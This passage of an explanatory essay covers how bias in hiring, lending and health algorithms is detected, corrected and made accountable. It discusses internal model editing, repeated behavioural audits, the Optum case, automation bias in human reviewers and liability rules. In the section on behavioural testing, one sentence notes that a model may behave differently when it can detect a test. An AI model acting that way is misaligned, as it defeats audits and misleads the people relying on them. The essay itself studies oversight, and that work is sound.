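Karvonen and Marks used the same kind of access to reduce bias in hiring. They ran open models on invented applications and recorded the internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. They took the difference between the average lists for Black and white applicants as a direction associated with race, then measured each CV's position along it. They edited the models to move every CV to the midpoint between the two groups' average positions, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged.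 If the averages were 3 and −1, for example, every CV would be moved to 1. They did the same for sex.

In realistic tests, where instructions not to discriminate had failed, the editing reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on CVs that had no names but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black college, although the direction it used came from a separate set of invented cases. This suggests that the models had been inferring race from the college and using it. A test of the outputs alone could have given only weak evidence of this. Scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly, by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the others.

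But the editing, like deleting race from the data, leaves a model unable to correct for past ratings that were unfair to one group. Karvonen and Marks also considered only Black and white candidates, and only men and women.

Finding a trace of race inside a model doesn't prove that race affected its decisions, since Tripathy and Buckmann found one in a model whose mortgage approvals were the same for Black and white names. To establish a cause, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the decision changes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) did this with models that hired at similar rates across race and sex. The models' internal readings for many qualities were slightly higher for the candidates they accepted, and changing the readings for adaptability and collaboration changed a candidate's chance of being hired.

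This still doesn't show why one applicant failed. Barez and colleagues explain that models often have several routes to the same answer, and that when researchers block one, another can take over. So if blocking a route changes nothing, the model may still have used it. The most detailed methods are also hard to apply to large models, and those that need less computation mostly reveal correlations. All of them require access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a model over the internet doesn't have.

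### What can spoil a behavioural test?

Testing from the outside can reveal both a gap between groups and the stage of development that widened it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) gave models invented candidates with precisely measured qualifications and stated traits, then calculated how much weight each fact carried. Models trained only on ordinary text showed small demographic effects. Versions trained further to follow instructions and human preferences were far more sensitive to demographic traits, favouring women and Black candidates and penalising disabled ones. A regulator with this result would know to ask about the further training.

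Random variation makes such results harder to get. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had models score the same 572 CVs seven times and picked the top five for each job. Though nothing had changed between runs, a typical run dropped 18% of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's average shortlists and 30% of those on GPT-6 Luna's. Adding a name or label that signalled sex, ethnicity or origin removed between 4% and 15% of candidates with the first model and between 25% and 50% with the second, about as many as chance alone could remove. Neither model showed a significant bias, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. A third model, JEV, which returns ratings without writing any text, was almost perfectly consistent, so the researchers could detect effects of about a tenth of a point out of 100.

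More runs can solve this problem for an auditor but only partly for an applicant. Suppose a model rejects a woman's CV in 60% of runs under her own name and 40% under another. About 95 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But assuming her name never helped her, 40 of every 60 rejections under it would probably have happened under the other name too. The chance that her name caused the rejection she received is therefore about one in three, and further runs can't show whether it did.

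The wording of the instructions also matters. In Karvonen and Marks's tests with Meta's company description, three leading models of the time favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to give reasons first, but it came back once they could accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who had tested only the version that asked for reasons first, without the 10% limit, would have cleared all three models, so auditors need the employer's exact instructions.

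An auditor also needs the same model that made the decision. A vendor can replace a model without changing its name or telling the employers who use it. If an applicant is rejected in January and the audit starts in March, the auditor may be testing a model that did not process the application. An employer can save a copy of a model it has downloaded, but only the vendor can preserve a model that the employer rents. Even the right version may behave differently when it can detect a test.

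### What an investigator can still do

| | Read the rule | Test the behaviour | Trace one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boosted trees | Not usefully | Yes, with exact results | Yes, but any short summary depends on the method |
| Language model | No | Yes, with many runs of the right version and instructions | Only in part, and only with access to its internals |
| Human official | Only the written criteria | Mostly as an average over many people or cases | No |

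Learned models are therefore much harder for investigators to read than conventional software and somewhat harder to trace, but not much harder to test. Felten's argument relied mainly on testing, so most of it still holds, provided that somebody keeps the model and lets an outsider run it.

Employers that want software to judge free text may have to accept a model nobody can read. Lenders, courts and welfare agencies mostly work from tables of facts, where a readable model may do about as well as an unreadable one. If they buy an unreadable model anyway, they should at least be able to show how many decisions the extra complexity improved.

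## Once a fault is found, which is easier to correct?

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote a 2004 study that found racial bias in hiring, with employers preferring applicants named Emily and Greg to those named Lakisha and Jamal. In 2019 he and three colleagues reported that a widely used health-care algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. He compared the two studies in a newspaper column, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), and argued that the algorithm's bias was easier to discover and correct. The hiring study had not shown which firms were at fault, and nobody had a reliable way to change managers' minds. His team had already built a prototype fix for the algorithm.

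### A model that predicted the wrong thing

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such model, sold by Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, doctors considered the rest of the top 45%, and patients below that were not considered.

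Outsiders rarely get to examine both a commercial model and what happened to the people it scored. In this case, the hospital that had bought the model gave the researchers access, according to Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans*. The researchers had no contact with Optum until they had finished. They could see the model's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, as well as later diagnoses, blood tests and bills for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

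The model did not use race, so there was no race field for an investigator to change. Yet at the score that guaranteed a place, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the model predicted next year's medical costs as a stand-in for illness. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less, probably because they had more trouble getting care, trusted doctors less or received different treatment. An accurate forecast of their costs therefore understated their illness.

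To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a benchmark that no working model achieved. The researchers also trained three models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

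| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the model then found fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that wants the programme to save money. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms make such trade-offs visible. A doctor who picks patients by judgment also weighs cost against illness, but nobody can list the selections the doctor would have made under different priorities and compare them.

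Doctors could have corrected the model's bias but mostly did not. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

### What became of the fix

Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, using the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

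The 84% comes from a test on stored records, and in 2019 the improvement was planned for a later version of the product. Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" and said that hospitals were meant to use other information too, above all the doctor's expertise, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). It later told reporters that the hospital had used the tool incorrectly. Obermeyer replied that everyone knew the model predicted cost, but everyone used it to predict risk. New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth asking it to prove the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

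Mullainathan wrote that many health systems had accepted his team's offer of free help. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that all the cost-predicting algorithms his team had checked for other insurers were biased. He said the same fixes had worked there, then added "or what we would expect them to work". Neither he nor Mullainathan gave a figure for how many more Black patients got a nurse as a result. There is strong evidence that the model could be corrected but much less that patients benefited.

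Obermeyer also found that most of the organisations he worked with had no list of the algorithms they used and no one in charge of them. When he suggested listing and testing them all, every organisation told him it sounded like a lot of work. Even a simple edit can take years if enough people have to agree to it. Doctors have long objected to medical formulas that adjust a result for the patient's race. The adjustment takes a minute to delete, but STAT (2024) describes the campaign to remove it as slow and patchy until 2020, when the issue became a flashpoint.

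### Can people change?

Mullainathan wrote that training against implicit bias, the associations people make unintentionally, has a modest effect at best. He linked to *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019), which reports an experiment with 3,016 employees of a global organisation. A short course increased support for women among the groups that had been less supportive, but their decisions at work did not change over the next 20 weeks. Some behaviour changed among people who were already strongly supportive.

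The effects of other training have faded much faster. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai and colleagues, 2016) tested nine brief interventions on 6,321 people. All nine reduced implicit preferences immediately, but none was still effective when tested several hours to several days later. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck and colleagues, 2021), a review of 418 experiments, found an average improvement of about a third of a standard deviation. But three-quarters of the experiments tested light interventions with unclear long-term effects, and the review found signs that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

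Basketball referees are the best counterexample. A study reported on the front page of the New York Times in May 2007 found that they called about 4% more fouls on a player when the whole crew was of a different race from him. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2014), Pope, Price and Wolfers compared the seasons before and after the publicity. From 2003 to 2006 the gap was 0.23 fouls per 48 minutes played. Over the next four seasons it was almost exactly zero.

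The league said it had not spoken to referees about the study or changed their training or incentives. The referees who left had not been unusually biased, and the league did not start using more mixed crews. Pope and colleagues concluded that the referees had probably changed their own behaviour. The later journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious, noting that players may have adjusted or that the league may have put pressure on referees. The change is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about 8% of the time. Referees also work in front of cameras, with every foul on record, whereas a recruiter who reads that recruiters are biased can more easily assume the finding is about other people.

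Organisations can also give people less discretion instead of trying to change their attitudes. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a common scale. *Racial Group Differences in Employment Interview Evaluations* (Huffcutt and Roth, 1998) found that interviewers rated Black and Hispanic applicants about a quarter of a standard deviation below white applicants on average, and that the gap was smaller in more structured interviews. Ratings can differ for reasons other than bias, so the smaller gap is only suggestive evidence that structure reduces bias.

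Sentencing offers better evidence, because in 2005 the Supreme Court removed the constraint by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Crystal Yang (2015) found in *Free at Last?* that Black defendants' sentences then grew by almost two months relative to white defendants' sentences, or 4% of the average sentence. The disparity was larger among judges appointed after the ruling, which suggests that judges appointed earlier had kept some of the habits they had formed under the mandatory guidelines.

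So Mullainathan seems right about changing minds, but employers and courts can instead write down more of the decision rule. This makes the human process more like a program and brings some of the same problems, since a bad guideline misleads every judge who follows it.

### Corrections that create new faults

A vendor can update a model for every customer at once, while a company with 500 recruiters has to retrain or supervise each of them. But a bad correction spreads just as widely. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model, for example, stopped wrongly flagging one group too often and began wrongly flagging others.

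Removing race from a model can also be the wrong correction. In his 2023 interview, Obermeyer described two women with no recorded family history of breast cancer, one Black and one white. The Black woman's relatives may have had less access to doctors, so a cancer could have gone undiagnosed, which makes her record weaker evidence of low risk. A screening model without race as an input will treat the two records alike. Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is technically easy, and that the hard part is choosing the variable.

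The customer may also be unable to make the change. A hospital that rents a model can stop using it or add its own rules, but only the vendor can retrain it. Lenders face a similar problem when a less discriminatory model exists but they disagree with an outside monitor about how much accuracy to give up.

Scrapping a biased model is simpler than correcting biased people, but it may leave the original fault in place. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring model that had learned from the company's past hiring to mark down women's CVs. *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (Logg, 2019) argues that outrage at the model let the managers who had made those past decisions escape scrutiny, and compares this to blaming a mirror for a bruise. If Amazon's recruiters went on choosing as before, women gained nothing from the model's removal, and the company lost a convenient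 way to measure the problem.

### The same person, rejected everywhere

Suppose five employers each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, someone who applies to all five has about a 3% chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same model with the same pass mark, and she sends them the same CV, the chance is 50%. Each employer could still have a perfect impact ratio, because the people rejected by all five need not share a race or sex.

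Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this "outcome homogenization" and tested for it on standard data sets from fairness research. Models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results for foundation models, which companies adapt to many tasks, were mixed and depended on how developers adapted the models. Two employers that use the same language model might therefore still reject different people. These benchmark experiments don't show how often the same model evaluates a real applicant twice.

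*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows mathematically that a shared model can make hiring worse even when it is more accurate than any one recruiter. In a simple example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is excellent. A shared algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time, so one of the firms hires her 80% of the time. Two recruiters working independently each recognise her only 60% of the time, but the second can still hire her when the first misses her, so together they hire her 60% + 40% × 60% = 84% of the time.

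Recruiters can share prejudices, so their second opinions are not fully independent. But when organizations share a model, a single correction can fix a fault everywhere the model is used, provided the fault is in the part they share. Optum's competitors had separate software but also predicted cost, so repairing Optum's model would not have helped the patients those competitors scored.

### Finding the people already harmed

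Correcting a model does not help the people who were refused under the old version unless the organisation reviews their cases, as Australia and Michigan eventually did.

Suppose the hospital wanted to find everyone who had missed a place because its model predicted cost. It would need each patient's inputs as they stood on the day of the decision, since diagnoses added later would make some people look sicker than anyone could then have known. It would also need the old version of the model, the cutoff, and a record of which patients doctors had considered and turned down, and why. It could then run the corrected model on the old inputs and list the patients who would have qualified. It could offer them places now, though they would already have gone several years without a nurse. Patients in the bottom 55% probably never knew the programme existed, so the hospital would have to contact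 them rather than wait for complaints.

The storage rules that Mullainathan and his co-authors proposed would preserve much of this. Mullainathan also wants a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine it. Redress would also require companies to store names and contact details, which creates a privacy risk.

If doctors had chosen the patients without a model, somebody would have to reread the files. At 20 minutes each, 50,000 files would take one reviewer about ten years, and the reviewer might share the doctors' bias. In hiring, the experiment with Emily and Lakisha could not lead to compensation for anyone, because the researchers had invented the applicants. The employers may have thrown out the CVs of the real people they turned away long ago.

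## Who answers when people and machines decide together?

American officials seldom pay damages personally for bad decisions. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl thought she was having her appendix out. She learned the truth only after she had married and failed to get pregnant. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that she could not sue him for damages, because judges have absolute immunity for their judicial acts. A higher court can still reverse a judge's decision, and voters or a disciplinary body can sometimes remove the judge.

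Most other officials have qualified immunity. If a caseworker or police officer violates someone's constitutional rights, the victim can win damages from that official only if earlier law had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. Even then, the official's employer usually pays. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found that police officers in 44 large US jurisdictions personally paid about 0.02% of the money awarded in civil-rights cases from 2006 to 2011. Private companies are similar. Federal appeals courts have generally held that Title VII lets people sue an employer for discrimination but not the manager who discriminated.

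Officials had little personal liability to begin with, so automation can't take much away. It may change organisations' liability more, sometimes in the claimant's favour. To hold an American city liable for an employee's violation of constitutional rights, the claimant must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. A program that the city bought and applies to everyone probably counts as a policy, whereas one caseworker's prejudice rarely does.

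### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument relies on a common view, set out on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2023), that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias thought society had to either give up such machines or accept the gap, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

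Much of the software that decides about jobs and benefits doesn't fit this description. Robodebt averaged people's incomes exactly as officials had planned. Many machine-learning models also stop learning before anyone uses them. Even when an organisation can't predict a particular mistake, it can often estimate how many to expect. A bank doesn't know which of its borrowers will default, but nobody would excuse it for failing to allow for defaults.

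*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises several replies to Matthias. Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap can appear only if people choose to build and use systems they can't control. Sven Nyholm sees a machine's actions as a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does, so they remain responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, writing about military robots, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance. Others would hold the machine responsible, but it can't suffer punishment or pay compensation, and its makers might use it to avoid blame.

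Champagne and Tonkens's proposal seems the most useful for hiring or benefits, because it doesn't require anyone to settle the philosophical questions first. Matthias may still be right about blame in some cases, since engineers could run every known test and still release a model that fails in a new way. But a court can order a company to compensate someone without finding that anyone there deserves blame, as it can in a disparate-impact case.

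### Who gets the blame?

When an automated system fails, people may blame whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and the system keeps its good reputation. Elish studied accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009.

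Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, gives a more recent example in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Detroit police arrested the wrong man after facial-recognition software produced a false match, and both the police chief and the vendors blamed the people who had used the software. Those people may well have been careless, but somebody more senior had bought it and decided how much checking a match needed before an arrest.

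Blame can also fall on the person who was refused. Lima and colleagues worry about explanations that tell people what would have changed the result, such as "You would have got the loan with more savings". These seem to give the applicant control, which makes the refusal look like her own failure even if she has no way to save more. Lima and colleagues also suggest that a system that gives reasons may seem like an agent that deserves blame itself, which would distract attention from its designers. They cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. However, those experiments don't show that adding an explanation increases the blame, and the claim about applicants also rests mostly on argument. Applicants who get no explanation are still in a worse position to challenge the decision.

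### Can a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Laws and company policies usually address these problems by requiring a person to oversee the system. Green reviewed 41 policies that require such oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools.

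The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested for it with 528 members of the US public. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four were about equally good, and two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Each participant did this four times, once without advice and three times with recommendations supposedly from an AI. One set was balanced, one mildly favoured a group and one strongly favoured it.

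For the better-paid jobs, participants without advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the system's bias was milder, participants' choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even people who called them poor.

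These results are striking, but the study's design made it easy to follow the advice. In the most biased conditions, the system recommended two of the four good candidates, so anyone who accepted both and added a third good candidate had chosen a majority from the favoured group. Since the four were about equal, none of these choices was individually a mistake. This is a serious problem for human oversight because, unless someone checks the totals, a reviewer could defend every decision they approved and still let a biased system exclude people for years.

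Professionals seem less deferential than the public. In a 2023 study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 recruitment and banking staff in Germany and Italy to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already taken a mental arithmetic test or played a game about repaying money, and the staff earned more if they chose someone who had done well. Some staff got advice from a model that used sex and nationality, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead to discrimination. Others got advice from a model that ignored both.

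The staff followed the two models equally often, but even when a model strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The discriminatory model still influenced them, as staff who used it favoured men, while staff without advice slightly favoured women. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A warning that the software discriminates may not help much if the reviewer thinks his employer wants him to use it.

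Other experiments also suggest that how much people defer depends on the person and the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites an experiment in which advice from an algorithm changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers, who have little reason to take care.

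The most encouraging evidence comes from recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job site whose software recommends 100 candidates for each vacancy. They can look at this list before they search the CV database, or ignore it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months, during which nobody retrained the model. (Kaya works for Jobindex.) Among the people whom recruiters contacted, the impact ratio for women was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and 0.85 when they used it. If the company had simply contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70.

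Recruiters chose when to use the list, perhaps for particular kinds of job, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence. Comparing people and software on the same vacancies is safer. Where recruiters used the list, its top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71. The candidates recruiters picked from it gave 0.79, and those they then found by searching gave 0.88. So a good part of the improvement came from the recruiters' freedom to look elsewhere, which a reviewer who can only approve or reject the software's suggestions doesn't have. The ratio shows that recruiters' choices were more equal, but it ignores qualifications, so it doesn't show that they were better.

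Better information may help reviewers a little. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions and showed them a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants were less biased with the chart than when deciding alone, but only marginally less biased than with balanced AI advice and no chart. The researchers generated the bias levels at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chart would help people resist a model that really was biased.

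People don't always improve decisions by overriding a machine more often. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test tended to hire worse people. That fits the evidence from bail decisions, where most judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score.

A human signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias in a legal dispute. But an employer could test its reviewers by adding fictitious applications with plainly wrong recommendations, much as airports show security staff fake images of weapons. A reviewer who normally catches half of such errors has about a one in a thousand chance of missing ten in a row.

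### When a score counts as the decision

A company that produces scores can say that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, took this position after a lender refused a woman a loan because of information SCHUFA had supplied. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, when she asked how the agency had worked out her score, it gave her only general information and said the rest was secret.

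European data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that a credit-scoring case fairly clearly met two of these conditions, because software produced the score and a refusal of credit is serious enough. The difficult question was whether producing a score counts as a decision when a bank decides whether to grant the loan.

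In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, a phrase quoted in PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies*. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was also concerned about a gap in people's protection. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, only the bank would have to explain it, and the bank usually didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

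The ruling places the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It doesn't make SCHUFA liable for every unfair refusal, and it doesn't define how much reliance is too much. A lender might tell its staff to depart from the score occasionally so that the lender can deny relying on it strongly. Records of overrides would help test that claim. If staff departed from the score in only two of 1,000 cases, it would be hard to argue that they were making the decisions.

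The same reasoning might apply to a hiring vendor whose scores employers nearly always follow. In a case against the vendor Workday, an American judge has allowed job applicants to argue instead that the company acted as the employers' agent.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose a woman who trained as an accountant abroad applies for a job. The employer uses a vendor's model, which gives her 41 out of 100, below the pass mark of 50. The vendor knows from its tests that the model underrates foreign qualifications, and says so in a technical manual. The employer's head of recruitment chose the pass mark without reading that part. A recruiter reviews every rejection, 240 in a four-hour afternoon, or one a minute. His screen shows her score and the words "limited match on qualifications". He clicks to confirm, and she gets a letter that repeats those words.

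| | What they know | What they can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | That the model underrates foreign qualifications | "We warned our customer, and our customer set the pass mark." |
| Employer | The pass mark, and how many people it rejects | "We bought a tested product, and a person checked every rejection." |
| Recruiter | Her CV, her score and the phrase on his screen | "I had a minute, and nobody told me about foreign qualifications." |
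| Applicant | What the letter says | "Apparently my qualifications weren't good enough." |

Everyone in the table is being honest. The recruiter had the least power to prevent the mistake, though he is the obvious person to blame because he made the final click. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data-protection supervisor, lists as a common mistake the assumption that the people overseeing a system have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override it.

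Four duties would make these denials harder to sustain. The employer could name a senior manager who must approve the software and the pass mark before anyone uses them, and must answer for both. That manager could no longer say that reading the manual was somebody else's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to software that scores recorded job interviews, and begins by writing down the task, the risks and how much the software does without a person.

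The employer should also log the applicant's data, the score, the version of the model, the pass mark and what the recruiter saw. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months, which may be too short if the applicant takes a year to find a lawyer. Records of overrides would show how often the recruiter disagreed with the software, and why. If he confirmed 9,000 rejections in a row at one a minute, the employer would struggle to argue that he had checked them carefully.

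Finally, the employer needs a contract that lets it or an independent expert test the model. The expert could rerun her application with an equivalent local qualification. If her score rose to 56, that would show that the foreign qualification had kept her from getting an interview. The contract should also allow a regulator or court to order this test, because the employer may prefer not to know the result.

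She shouldn't have to work out how to divide the blame before she gets a remedy. The simplest arrangement is for the employer to be fully liable to her and then recover some of the money from the vendor. This follows the approach Bovens described, of holding one organisation liable as a whole, and it gives employers a reason to choose vendors carefully. But a small employer may have to accept the vendor's standard contract, which may cap what the vendor owes. Direct claims against vendors matter because such a cap would leave the vendor, which can correct the model, with little reason to do so.

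Vendors and employers may also disagree about what counts as a fault. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* asks whether an employer's reviewer has to accept the vendor's definition of fairness. If the vendor designed its model to pass equal shares of each group, and the employer wants equal error rates, a reviewer who follows the employer's instructions could make the results less fair by the vendor's standard.

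### Would these duties only produce paperwork?

Lima and colleagues warn of "ethics washing", in which companies adopt superficial measures such as explanations to avoid government regulation. Any of the four duties could become similarly superficial. The written legal warning about Robodebt, for example, protected nobody while it sat in a file. Green would have agencies justify an algorithm, and produce evidence that any human oversight works, before the public decides whether they may use it, so the documents would at least reach people who could reject the algorithm.

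Making a named person responsible can have consequences when a regulator enforces it. British banking rules make particular executives answerable for particular parts of a bank. After TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and many of them couldn't use their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to properly supervise the company that built the system. Using an outside supplier didn't excuse him. His fine was small compared with the bank's, but few recruitment managers have had to consider the risk of being fined personally.

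Courts could also count missing records against an employer. If the employer has no log for the rejected accountant, a court could presume that the model rejected her for the reason she alleges, and leave the employer to prove otherwise. In 2022 the European Commission proposed something similar for companies that disobeyed an order to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. A presumption like this would be hard on a small firm that lost its logs by accident, so it might be fairer to apply it only to records that the law clearly required the firm to keep.

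An employer could still satisfy the rule requiring a named owner by choosing a junior compliance officer who would take the blame for the software's decisions but have no power to turn it off.
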